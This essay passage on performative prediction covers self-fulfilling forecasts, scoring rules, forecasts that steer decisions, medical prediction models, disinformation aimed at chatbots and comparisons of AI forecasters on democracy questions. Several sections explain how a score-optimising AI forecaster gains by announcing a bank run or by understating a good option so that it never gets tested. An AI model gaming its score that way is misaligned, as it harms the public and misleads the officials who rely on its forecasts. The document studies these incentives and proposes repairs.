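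In 1954, Herbert Simon proved that an election forecast can remain correct after it is announced, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved the same for market prices. Both proofs require that the quantity stay within fixed limits, as a probability does, and respond to the announcement without sudden jumps. These conditions are enough because, on a graph of the actual probability against the announced one, each from 0 to 100 per cent, an unbroken line from the left edge of the square to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal.

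The flood service can find this point by solving the equation before it announces anything, so it doesn't have to publish a series of wrong forecasts first. Grunberg and Modigliani explained this in *Reflexive Prediction*, a reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, who they thought had misunderstood their theorem.

To do that, the service has to know the equation. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster must know how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. If the residents are more sceptical than the service thinks, and the true equation is 0.8 − 0.2*p*, then announcing a 50 per cent chance of disaster makes the actual chance 70 per cent.

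Sudden jumps in the response to a forecast can also leave no correct forecast. Suppose a government takes preventive action only when the forecast is at least 40 per cent, which halves the risk from 60 per cent to 30. Any forecast of 40 per cent or more then leads to a risk of 30 per cent, and any lower forecast leads to a risk of 60. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in well-behaved models of an economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

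*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can stay calibrated despite such jumps by choosing forecasts partly at random. In the government example, the forecaster could announce 39 per cent about a third of the time and 40 per cent otherwise. The forecasts and the actual risk would then both average 39.7 per cent. Anyone who grouped the 39s and 40s together would find them perfectly calibrated, but each forecast would be wrong by 10 or 21 points.

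### Stable forecasts and best-scoring forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers usually deal with shifts like this by retraining the model on the new outcomes, but the retrained model changes the outcomes again.

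Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of forecast that a developer might aim for. A stable forecast is the best one for the outcomes it has produced, so retraining on those outcomes does not change it. The best-scoring forecast has the lowest error when every forecast is judged on the outcomes it would produce.

A version of their coin-tossing example shows the difference. Suppose the chance of an event is 70 per cent, plus a fifth of the amount by which the announced forecast exceeds 50. A developer who announces 70 will see the event happen 74 per cent of the time. Retraining raises the forecast to 74, then 74.8, and it settles at 75, which is stable. The expected Brier score for any forecast is

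(announced − actual)² + actual × (1 − actual)

Announcing 75 per cent gives a score of 0.1875. Announcing 83.3 per cent raises the actual chance to only 76.7 per cent, so the forecast is wrong by almost 7 percentage points, yet the score improves to 0.1833. The last term in the score, luck, is normally fixed, but here the forecaster can reduce it by making the event more certain.

A stable forecast can also score badly. If an event happens with whatever probability the forecaster announces, every forecast is self-consistent, including 50 per cent, which has the worst expected score, 0.25. Announcing 0 or 100 per cent would score perfectly. Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can pass every calibration test and still have the highest error possible.

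### A bank run that improves the score

Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of a run this week if the announced probability of a run is below 30 per cent. If the announced probability is 30 per cent or higher, depositors panic and the chance is 98 per cent. Forecasts of 5 per cent and 98 per cent are both self-consistent, because announcing either one makes it accurate.

| Announced | Actual chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
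|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 |

A lower score is better, so a forecaster judged only on accuracy does better by announcing the run. The harm would not show in its record. If it announced 98 per cent for 100 such banks, about 98 would have runs, as forecast. If a rival announced 5 per cent, about 95 of the banks would avoid a run, and the rival would be just as well calibrated but have a worse score.

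The Brier score rewards honesty only when the forecast does not affect the event. John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that the problem affects every strictly proper score. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, meaning that it does not match the probability that results from announcing it. In their simulations with a version of the Brier score, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. In their bank-run example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are self-consistent, but announcing 100 per cent earns the best Brier score, even though the chance of a run would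 then be about 95 per cent.

An AI forecaster tuned on past questions has little opportunity to learn to make its predictions come true, because its forecasts can't change outcomes that have already happened. Selection between forecasters is a more immediate concern. A regulator that tried two forecasters on live questions and kept the one with the better score would keep the one whose public forecasts of bank runs caused them, even if neither system had been built to do so.

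Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- **Change the scoring rule.** For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can design scores that bring the best report as close as they like to a self-consistent one, provided the forecast's influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two possible outcomes.
- **Change the training.** Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe a way of training a system so that it adjusts its forecasts without taking credit for their effect on events. This also leads to self-consistent forecasts.
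- **Audit the forecaster.** Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs scores that use audits to discourage manipulation. Somebody then has to carry out the audits.

The first two repairs don't solve the bank's problem, because a forecast of 98 per cent is already self-consistent. Accuracy is no reason to prefer 5 per cent, so someone has to choose it on the grounds that bank runs are bad. A regulator that knew both figures could honestly publish the lower one.

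The flood service would be tempted to exaggerate instead. Announcing 100 per cent would cut the chance of a disaster to 20 per cent, compared with 50 per cent after the honest warning. This might save lives the first time, but residents would soon notice that only one in five of the disasters announced as certain happened, and the next warning would have less effect.

### Forecasts about options nobody takes

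Officials can avoid some of this by asking for a separate forecast for each possible response. Suppose the strait has closed. The ministry could ask how likely it is to reopen within a month if the government negotiates, and how likely if the government sends escorts. These need to be causal forecasts, for the reasons given earlier. The government's choice of one option does not by itself make either forecast wrong.

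*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains that when forecasts affect which option a government takes, only that option gets a score. Suppose a government wants to reopen a strait, and negotiation has a 60 per cent chance of working while escorts have a 20 per cent chance. If a forecaster reports both honestly, the government negotiates, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecaster instead reports 10 per cent for negotiation and 20 for escorts, the government sends the escorts. The expected score improves to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 (lower is better), because the escorts' failure is easier to predict. The government never tries negotiating, so nobody finds out that the 10 per cent was false, and its chance of reopening the strait falls from 60 to 20 per cent.

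Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that no symmetric score, meaning one that treats success and failure alike, can prevent this when the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast. They constructed an asymmetric score that does so for a single forecaster. However, scores of this kind only encourage the forecaster to identify the best option and say accurately how good it is. They give it no firm reason to be accurate about the other options, and officials may need those forecasts if the first choice proves impossible.

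*Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) proposes fixing this by choosing partly at random, so that every option has some chance of being tested. The government might take the better-looking option 95 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent. It would then divide each penalty by the chance of choosing that option, which multiplies penalties on the unlikely option by 20. On average, both forecasts then count in full. The honest forecaster's expected penalty is 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40, and the dishonest one's is 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65.

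In this example, the randomness lowers the government's chance of success from 60 to 58 per cent. That is a small reduction, but a minister would have to tell parliament that she had sent warships because of a random number. She would also have to commit beforehand to following the draw, since the incentive disappears if everyone expects her to ignore it. And with penalties multiplied by 20, a forecaster's score would depend heavily on a few unlucky draws. The method suits small, repeated choices, such as which reminder letter to send to taxpayers.

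*Joint Scoring Rules* avoids the random draw by making forecasters compete in a game where one can gain only what another loses, so none benefits from steering the government towards a predictable failure. If a rival gives negotiation a 60 per cent chance of success and the government follows the more optimistic forecast, it negotiates, and the forecaster that said 10 per cent loses by 0.25 on average. This works only if the rival's forecast is accurate enough to expose a false one, and two systems built on the same model might both underrate negotiation for the same reason.

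### Election forecasts and turnout

Experiments on election forecasts give some evidence of how strongly people react to published probabilities. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, told 4,151 Americans about an invented Senate race. Some read that their preferred candidate would get 55 per cent of the vote, while others read the same forecast expressed as an 87 per cent chance of winning. The first group expected the candidate to get 56.5 per cent of the vote, and the second expected 64.6 per cent.

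A second study tested behaviour. In each of five rounds, 1,171 people joined a team and could pay $1 to vote, having been told that voting would help their team win. They gained $2 if it won and lost $2 if it didn't. The researchers set the announced chances of winning at random. When one team had a 70 per cent chance, turnout was 3.4 percentage points lower than at even odds, and at 90 per cent it was 6.9 points lower. Changes in the forecast vote share had no detectable effect on turnout.

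The statistician Nate Silver, whose own site publishes election probabilities, said the evidence did not support the paper's claims. The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the dispute in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen had also found that probabilities make a lead look bigger, but they found no significant effect on whether people intended to vote (854 people, p = 0.13). Westwood and colleagues found no clear effect on intentions in their survey either. They replied that 93 per cent of their respondents said they would vote, which left little room for an effect, and that saying so takes no effort.

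Field experiments have had mixed results. According to Westwood and colleagues, telling people by telephone that a race was close raised turnout among those reached, but postcards had no effect, perhaps because people didn't read them. Westwood and colleagues list *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017), a large study of the 2010 elections for state governors, among the studies that found no effect. Gelman concluded that he did not know whether published probabilities could swing an election.

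Lower turnout changes the winner only if it affects one side more than the other. In a race that would end 51 to 49, the leader loses if 4 per cent of the leader's supporters stay at home and everyone else votes. Westwood and colleagues found no sign in their game that the leading and trailing teams reacted differently. They suspect that real forecasts hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 because Democrats saw more of them, but they infer this from media audiences and surveys. The experiments make it likely that a published probability can change behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence that one has changed an election result.

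Markets can react to a forecast within minutes. On election night in 2018, the site FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of winning the House of Representatives because its model had processed partial vote counts incorrectly. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt went above 50 per cent and that US government bond yields rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Some traders may have misread the counts themselves, but the timing suggests that others followed the forecast.

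### Accurate medical models that can harm patients

A hospital can harm its patients by following a model whose forecasts appear to become more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with late-stage cancer because the treatment has side effects. The hospital uses a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only the patients with better predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse predicted survival, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it.

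Here is the example with invented numbers, for 100 patients of each kind.

| Policy | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| Treat only those with better forecasts | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Thirty more patients die under the new policy. Doctors often measure a model's discrimination by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen non-survivor, counting ties as half. This probability rises from 0.66 to 0.80 because the patients who lost their treatment already had poor forecasts and now do worse. The Brier score stays at 0.205. If the hospital then retrains the model on the new outcomes, the Brier score improves to 0.16, and the new forecasts will continue to support the same harmful policy.

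Calibration does reveal the change, since the model gave the fast-growing group a 50 per cent chance of survival and only 20 per cent survived. In the setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed any outcomes, so it was useless for their decisions. A model's accuracy can also fall because it helped patients. If doctors give heart drugs to people with a high predicted risk and the drugs work, fewer of those people will have heart attacks than predicted, and the model will discriminate less well.

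These results are mathematical, and simulations suggest that harmful cases can arise without unusual treatment effects. The results assume that doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody, and they include no documented case of this harm at a hospital. But doctors do use forecasts in the way that could cause it. For one type of lung cancer, they use prognostic scores specifically to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly.

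### Reading a record when people heeded the warnings

Governments face the same problem when they judge an AI forecaster by its past warnings. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) notes that an epidemic forecast may look far too high afterwards because it led to measures that stopped the disease from spreading. Tournament scores provide little evidence about this effect, since few people who can affect the outcomes act on a tournament bot's forecasts.

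Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 separate potential crises a 60 per cent chance, officials act on every warning, and 30 of the crises happen. The forecasts may have been right and the officials' action may have halved the risk, or the risk may have been 30 per cent all along and the action useless. The record is the same in both cases, so neither the forecast's supplier nor a critic can use it to show whether the other 30 expected crises were prevented or were false alarms.

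Recalibrating on this record could be dangerous because it would lower the system's forecasts in such cases to 30 per cent. Officials who act only at 40 per cent or more would then do nothing, and if the original forecasts were right, crises would occur in 60 of the next 100 cases. The next recalibration would raise the forecasts again. Developers should therefore leave warnings that officials acted on out of the recalibration data, or have the system forecast what will happen if nobody acts.

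To make the forecasting record easier to interpret, officials should note when they saw each forecast, what they did about it and when. They can then separately score the warnings that nobody acted on. This comparison is imperfect because officials tend to ignore warnings they have reason to doubt, and those may have been less likely to come true.

A ministry could withhold a random fifth of its warnings from staff for minor matters, such as predicted delays at a border crossing, but no government should try this with floods or epidemics. If 12 of 20 withheld warnings came true, compared with 24 of the 80 that staff acted on, this would support both the forecast probability of 60 per cent and the claim that acting halves the risk. With only 20 withheld warnings, however, the true rate without action could be anywhere from about 39 to 78 per cent.

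When a warning can change the outcome it predicts, officials can score forecasts of things the warning can't change. A flood service's record should include the height of the river, which doesn't depend on how many people leave town. If the service forecasts river height well but disasters are rarer than it predicted, the residents' response probably prevented some of them. If the river keeps peaking well below the forecast, the service has been exaggerating.

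## Forecasting when the information is disputed or manipulated

The seventh premise of the argument for reliance is that the information behind a forecast is honest. A flood service's record of river heights, for example, is useful only if nobody has tampered with the gauge. Many people may want to distort the information. A government can publish false reports for an AI forecaster to find, and a campaign can trade to move a market price that the forecaster consults. The organisation that words the question, the company that trains the model and the person who rules on the outcome can also favour one side, sometimes without meaning to.

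### False and one-sided reports

Suppose the ministry's AI forecaster puts the chance of a closure at 12 per cent, then finds a report that a navy is laying mines in the strait. If such reports are twice as likely to appear before a closure as at other times, the odds double and the probability rises to 21 per cent. But if three websites carry the same report and the system counts each as separate evidence, it doubles the odds three times:

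0.136 × 2 × 2 × 2 ≈ 1.09

which is a probability of 52 per cent. If the navy invented the mines to frighten its neighbours, the right answer may still be 12.

Some propaganda may already be aimed at AI systems. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, publishes millions of articles a year that few people read. In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about false claims from the network, and they repeated the claims about a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested chatbots later that year and found that they repeated such claims in only about 5 per cent of answers, mostly on subjects that better sources had neglected. Some of NewsGuard's questions were leading, which may explain part of the difference. Neither test involved forecasts, but governments often ask about subjects with little good coverage.

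AI forecasters may also find propaganda easier to read than journalism. Telling the Future notes that they can't always read web pages that people can, particularly pages that depend on JavaScript. They can read a propaganda site that is free and plainly built.

Accurate information can also change a forecast drastically if someone chooses which facts to include. Before the 2026 midterms, Rational Ground's *The AIs Have Started Calling Races. Here’s What They Said* described an experiment in which Claude and ChatGPT wrote scenes of a television anchor announcing the winner of a race. Given only the candidates' names and the date, both models mostly had the Republican winning the Texas Senate seat. Given a short briefing on polls and fundraising, they had the Democrat winning in every scene, although the site's own model gave him only a 65 per cent chance. The experiment was informal, and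 writing a scene is not the same as estimating a probability. Still, the briefing affected the announced winner more than the choice of model did.

It is hard to find good evidence on how much false news shifts the forecasts of commercial systems, or on which defences work. Developers could test this by adding invented articles to a stored copy of the web, like the one FutureSearch uses for backtests, and measuring how much the forecasts change. A ministry should ask for these results before it relies on a system in a dispute with another state.

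As one possible defence, Preseen scores news pundits' track records to decide which to include, according to the Hindustan Times. This should filter out people who are often wrong, but not someone who is usually right and lies once about something important. Preseen's system also uses official sources, such as Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans, but these offer little protection when officials are the ones deceiving people. A government that falsified its unemployment figures would corrupt both the evidence for a forecast and the figure later used to judge whether the forecast was right.

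### Moving a price or a crowd forecast

Manipulating a market price can be cheap compared with what the manipulator hopes to gain. Suppose a candidate has a 40 per cent chance of winning, and her campaign buys a million one-dollar contracts at an average of 50 cents, pushing the price from 40 cents to 60. The campaign expects to lose 10 cents per contract, or $100,000, but might accept that loss to get headlines about her momentum. An AI forecaster that gave the market two-thirds of the weight, about what worked best in Bridgewater's test, would raise its forecast by about 13 percentage points.

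If enough other traders notice, they can profit by selling until the price returns to 40. In 2025 the economists Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi reported an experiment in which they moved prices at random in 817 markets on Manifold, a prediction site. The effects faded but were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders and more trading were harder to move, so a market on a presidential election is probably safer from manipulation than one on a distant port.

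Metaculus forecasters don't place bets, so manipulators aren't deterred by the risk of losing money. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, Scott Alexander asks what would happen if a hundred Democrats joined and gave the most pessimistic answers they could. Metaculus told him that its security was good and that the medians it uses to combine forecasts are harder to move than averages.

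The median resists small attacks better than the average does. If 86 honest forecasters give answers around 10 per cent and 30 newcomers answer 99, the average rises to 33 per cent, but the median rises only to a forecast higher than about two-thirds of the honest ones. But Alexander's hundred newcomers would outnumber the 86, and the median would jump to 99 unless Metaculus caught them. He thinks the site is safe for now because nobody cares enough to attack it. That would change if governments began to act on its numbers.

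Forecasting companies also have money in these markets. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's Kalshi portfolio, which started at $100,000, had grown by 6 per cent since June. A supplier could profit from its bet if clients read its forecast and traded in the same direction. Nothing suggests that FutureSearch has exploited this, but a public body should ask its suppliers to disclose their bets on anything they forecast for it.

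### Three AI forecasters on threats to democracy

*A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) is a good recent example of forecasting on disputed subjects. In it, Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, compared forecasts of events such as officials defying a court or losing candidates refusing to concede. The forecasts came from the Metaculus community and from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, and 568 political scientists provided answers on six of the questions.

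These are some of the forecasts for 2025–2026:

| Event | Metaculus | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A senior military leader joins a campaign or takes a civilian executive post | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% | Yes |
| A firm gets a $100m government benefit after $1m in spending linked to the president | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% | Yes |
| A state loses its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% | Open |
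| The Justice Department goes after a high-profile opponent | 45% | 41% | 84% | 89% | Open |
| The government alters or delays a major economic statistic | 25% | 14% | 38% | 85% | Open |
| An official tells police not to enforce a federal court order | 19% | 8% | 67% | 14% | Open |
| Two or more losing candidates refuse to concede | 17% | 42% | 26% | 37% | Open |

Some of the gaps may be due to timing. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) dates Mantic's forecasts to 16 June and the Metaculus figures to 11 August, with the other two in between.

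The correlation between the Metaculus forecasts and the median AI forecast was 0.88 for 2027–2028, but only 0.30 for 2025–2026, a period already more than three-quarters over. Part of the difference arises because some events had already happened once and were easy to rate as likely to happen again. Without those events, the correlation for 2027–2028 was 0.65. But Bright Line Watch found that many of the disagreements about 2025–2026 were over whether something that had already happened met the criteria.

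Preseen and FutureSearch sometimes caught facts that everyone else had missed. Both pointed out that Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed to run for Congress less than six months after leaving active duty. FutureSearch also found that the Department of Homeland Security had awarded a contract worth over $100 million to the GEO Group, which had given $1 million to a political fund linked to President Trump. Metaculus resolved the questions on both matters as Yes. A third challenge, about mergers, led Metaculus to annul that question.

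In the four other large disagreements of this kind, Bright Line Watch judged the AI forecasters' evidence too weak to recommend a Yes. Of the seven challenges, two succeeded, one voided the question and four failed. That rate is useful for a cheap audit of human rulings, but far too low for a ministry to rely on an AI forecaster's unchecked statement that something has already happened.

Bright Line Watch lowered the political scientists' forecasts on the six questions they were asked, because experts had been too pessimistic in the past. After this adjustment, all the forecasters gave a 4 to 11 per cent chance that habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court, would be suspended in 2027–2028. They differed more on whether an official would order police not to enforce a court ruling in those years. Metaculus gave this a 45 per cent chance, while the experts and AI forecasters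 gave it 11 to 24 per cent.

### Choosing and wording the questions

Bright Line Watch's questions also feed an index of threats to democracy. According to Metaculus's announcement, *U.S. Democracy Threat Index*, the index is the average probability across 39 questions, so it depends on which questions are included. If the average is 39 per cent and the organisers add five events with a 5 per cent chance each, the index falls to 35 per cent even if the state of democracy hasn't changed.

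In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander identifies a possible partisan bias in the wording of questions about government favours. The questions count spending on a cryptocurrency linked to the president, a form of corruption he associates so far only with Republicans. Leaving it out would have missed a real way to pay bribes. But an organiser who searched harder for one party's misconduct than the other's could have written the same questions, and readers can't tell from the wording alone why the cryptocurrency was included.

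Alexander also doubts the index's figures for 2021 to 2024, because the organisers wrote the questions in 2025 and then checked how many of the events had already happened. Question writers tend to think of current dangers, so finding fewer of these events in earlier years doesn't prove that democracy was healthier then.

Careless wording can spoil a forecasting question even when there is no bias. The merger question misstated what the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission do, and nobody could have answered it without private information about when the agencies got involved.

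AI forecasters make it easy for people to word a question so that it gets the answer they want. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes Metaculus's Autocast, which people can use to forecast nearly any question. A politician could try twenty versions of a question and publish only the one with the most convenient answer. A public body can prevent this by fixing the wording before it asks for a forecast and publishing every version it tried. It could also have people from opposing parties write the questions together when the subject is politically sensitive.

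### Who rules on the outcome

If a single source determines whether a forecast is judged correct, someone can change the result by changing the source. In November 2025, bets on the war in Ukraine depended on a battlefield map published by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. Shortly before one set of bets came due, somebody altered the map to show a Russian advance near the town of Myrnohrad. The institute removed the change and called it unauthorised, but there is no public proof that a bettor was behind it.

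Bettors can also put pressure on the people who report events. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a journalist at the Times of Israel, said gamblers had threatened him to make him change a report about an Iranian missile strike. Astral Codex Ten describes such threats as rare and bets that exploit the fine print as the bigger problem. A false ruling on a bet also affects AI forecasters, because it enters a system's track record and may enter the data its developer uses for recalibration.

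Honest people can also disagree about rulings, such as whether a losing candidate's silence counts as a refusal to concede. Bright Line Watch's *Concessions and non-concessions in the 2020 and 2022 elections for Congress* found that 31 per cent of losing major-party candidates never publicly acknowledged the result, but only 8 per cent explicitly refused to concede, so counting silence as refusal would make refusals look much more common.

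Sources can also seem to conflict because of timing. Anchorage Daily News' *Two Republicans who lost their Senate races refuse to concede* (2024) appeared nine days after the election, yet Metaculus lists the outcome for 2023–2024 as No. Both can be right if the criteria give candidates more than nine days to concede.

The same problem came up after the 2026 midterms. The day after the vote, the Associated Press's *False claims of rigged elections are limited* reported that many defeated Republicans had conceded. In Kansas, however, the Republican candidate for governor was 5,557 votes behind and wanted "another look" at the count, according to KSAL's *Masterson Calls For “Another Look”*. Hanson (2026), in *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes*, reports that Senator Dan Sullivan conceded a week after the AP called his race and a day after the state certified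 it.

Metaculus does not appear to have formally ruled on the concession question by early December. If it rules No, Mantic's forecast of 42 per cent will have a Brier penalty of 0.176, compared with 0.029 for the Metaculus community and 0.020 for the experts' adjusted forecast of 14 per cent. All three AI forecasters would do worse than the humans, but one question is very little evidence of who forecasts better.

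Some questions have no answer that both sides would accept. In June, Metaculus listed an 85 per cent chance that the midterms would be "considered 'free and fair'", which raises the question of whose judgement counts. In a poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Election trust rebounds as two-thirds of Americans say midterms ‘free and fair’* (2026), 93 per cent of Democrats but only 46 per cent of Republicans agreed that they were. However, when Van Green (2026), in *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*, asked voters the narrower question of whether their own ballots were counted accurately, 81 per cent of those who had backed Republicans were confident that they were.

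Rulings on political behaviour can also go out of date. Before the election, political scientists widely expected prominent Republicans to deny the results. On 6 November, Langfitt (2026) reported in *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* that this hadn't happened. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times reported that Trump no longer accepted the losses. A judge who ruled on 6 November might have had to reverse the ruling by then.

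### Are AI forecasters politically neutral?

Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten that people may be slower to suspect a machine of bias than to suspect a pundit, but he doesn't claim that machines are unbiased. A company might bias its model by choice or on a government's orders, or the model might pick up bias from its training text without anyone intending it.

A forecaster is politically neutral here if its errors don't favour one side. A system that exaggerates the left's chances and understates the right's can still look well calibrated overall, as the coastal and inland flood forecasts did. Officials should ask for separate calibration figures for events that would help each side.

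Forecasts that appear politically biased may have another explanation. Without a briefing, the models in Rational Ground's experiment mostly predicted Republican wins in close Senate races in Texas, Ohio and Kansas, but those states have usually voted Republican. In Bright Line Watch's comparison, FutureSearch gave the events of 2027–2028 an average chance of 42 per cent, Mantic 34 and Preseen 31. FutureSearch's higher average could reflect a harsher view of the government or just a looser reading of the criteria. The systems also drew on different historical periods. To estimate how often governments prosecute their opponents, a forecaster could use the fifty years since Watergate or only the last two years, and people with different politics will often disagree about which is right.

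### Will markets discipline a biased forecaster?

To deal with biased models, Alexander proposes having models bet in a prediction market. A model whose political bias distorts its forecasts will lose money to one with undistorted forecasts, so people can follow the winning model or ignore individual models and use the market price. He expects AI to improve these markets because hundreds of cheap agents could bet on each question.

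On short-term questions with clear outcomes and many traders, he is probably right. A model that paid 60 cents for contracts worth 50 cents would lose 10 cents on each, and its owners would have a reason to fix it. But hundreds of agents built on the same few models would share many errors, so they would add less than the same number of independent agents.

A bigger weakness is that markets reward forecasters for predicting the ruling, which may differ from what happened. Suppose an event has a 30 per cent chance, but the judge is biased and will rule Yes half the time even if it doesn't happen. The contract then pays out with a probability of

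0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65

An AI that bets on the true probability of 30 per cent will lose its money to one that has learned how the judge behaves. If people then trust the richer AI, they will be trusting the one that has learned the judge's bias.

A party could avoid market discipline by publishing its AI's biased forecasts without betting on them. Or it could let the AI bet honestly on thousands of questions about elections and interest rates, build up an excellent record, and bias only its forecasts about the effects of immigration over thirty years. Markets rarely cover such questions, and no bet on one would pay out in time to expose the bias. Market discipline is therefore weakest on long-term policy questions, where a biased forecast would be most useful to the AI's owner.

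### Prediction and power

The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whose book *Prophecy* is about prediction and power, takes a much darker view. According to Harford, she argues that the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. On this view, a powerful organisation that makes a confident prediction may be stating what it intends to do. Harford adds that forecasts are often attempts to shape the future, and he finds it unsettling that very accurate ones might depend on systems controlled by the largest companies.

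Véliz's point applies to forecasts about what a government will do. Metaculus gave a 53 per cent chance that the Justice Department would investigate or prosecute a high-profile opponent in 2027–2028. The department could make that forecast true or false by its own decision. If an AI forecaster under the government's control announced that an opponent was likely to face charges, some people might mistake a political choice for an inevitable event. A forecast can also help cause the event it predicts, as with the bank runs.

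The argument is weaker where the forecaster can't control the outcome. A company can't control the weather it forecasts, and a firm that predicts a foreign election has little power over who wins. Forecasts can also help people who have little power. For example, the index from Bright Line Watch, a group of academics, gives the public a way to notice if a government becomes more threatening.

It is also unclear how concentrated control over forecasting will be. Individuals can afford to build scaffolds, so no single company controls them. But the few companies that supply the best models could change which questions all the systems built on them will forecast. Governments that rely on AI forecasters should test models from several suppliers.

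Even a neutral forecaster could give its owner power. Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that he is "a little bit scared" that Russia or China might have better systems. A state that could predict its rivals' decisions better than they could predict its own would have an advantage even if it distorted no forecasts. Betting markets would not remove that advantage, because the state would have no reason to reveal its forecasts. So even if Alexander is right that competition will make public forecasts fairer, Véliz could still be right to worry about who owns the private ones.

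### When each side cites its own forecaster

Opposing parties could already find AI forecasts that support their positions. In Bright Line Watch's comparison, FutureSearch gave an 87 per cent chance that at least two American judges or legislators would be victims of murder or attempted murder by non-state actors in 2027–2028, while Preseen gave 27 per cent. A party that wanted emergency security powers could cite FutureSearch, and its opponents could cite Preseen. Alexander expects something similar between countries if governments impose their own biases on their AI.

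The first step is to find out whether the two forecasters disagree about the future. Each side should put the same question to both systems, in the same words, and publish the systems' reasons and sources. In the case of Nancy Lacore, a gap of more than 90 points came from a single fact that one forecaster had missed. Checking such a fact may take an analyst ten minutes.

If a real disagreement remains, the two sides can test it on events that will resolve soon. Suppose one AI gives each of a series of unrelated events a 60 per cent chance and the other gives each 30 per cent. If one of them is right, it will take about 16 events on average to move the odds from even to 20 to 1 in its favour. The two sides have to choose the events together, or each will choose those that suit its own system.

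The two sides also have to agree beforehand on who will decide whether a forecast came true, and on what evidence. Rival parties in one country may accept the ruling of a court or an election office. Hostile states may accept neither, but they might agree to count tankers passing through a strait using satellite images from several companies. If the sides can't agree on any such measure, each side's forecaster will have an excellent record by that side's count, and more forecasts won't settle which one is right.

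## Relying on machine forecasts in a crisis

If a blockade closes a strait, a ministry will need forecasts more than usual but will have less reason to trust them. The AI forecaster earned its record mostly in ordinary weeks, when conditions were very different. In a blockade, tankers switch off their tracking signals and ports stop publishing figures, so reports come in late or wrong. One of the governments involved may also have planted some of them. Shipping companies and navies react to forecasts within hours. Officials who would normally spend an afternoon checking the forecaster's sources have to brief the cabinet in twenty minutes.

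These problems make one another harder to correct. Suppose infections double every week and case reports take two weeks to arrive. The latest count is then a quarter of the current number, and a forecaster can correct for the delay by multiplying it by four. But if the government closed schools ten days ago, growth may have slowed, and multiplying by four could give far too high a number. The first reports from after the closure won't arrive for another four days.

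No AI forecaster of the kind the ministry uses seems to have a published record from any war or outbreak, including those of 2026. The best evidence comes from more specialised systems that have been used in real emergencies.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, publishes the same figure from surveillance reports, but usually about two weeks late. Search data is available immediately, so Google's system could in principle give an earlier warning.

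*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) explains how Google Flu Trends went wrong. The developers searched 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points from the CDC. If only one irrelevant term in 100,000 happened to rise and fall with the flu, 500 terms would match by accident. The developers removed some obvious ones, such as searches about high-school basketball, which is also popular in winter. But the system was still partly detecting winter, and it completely missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which spread outside the usual season.

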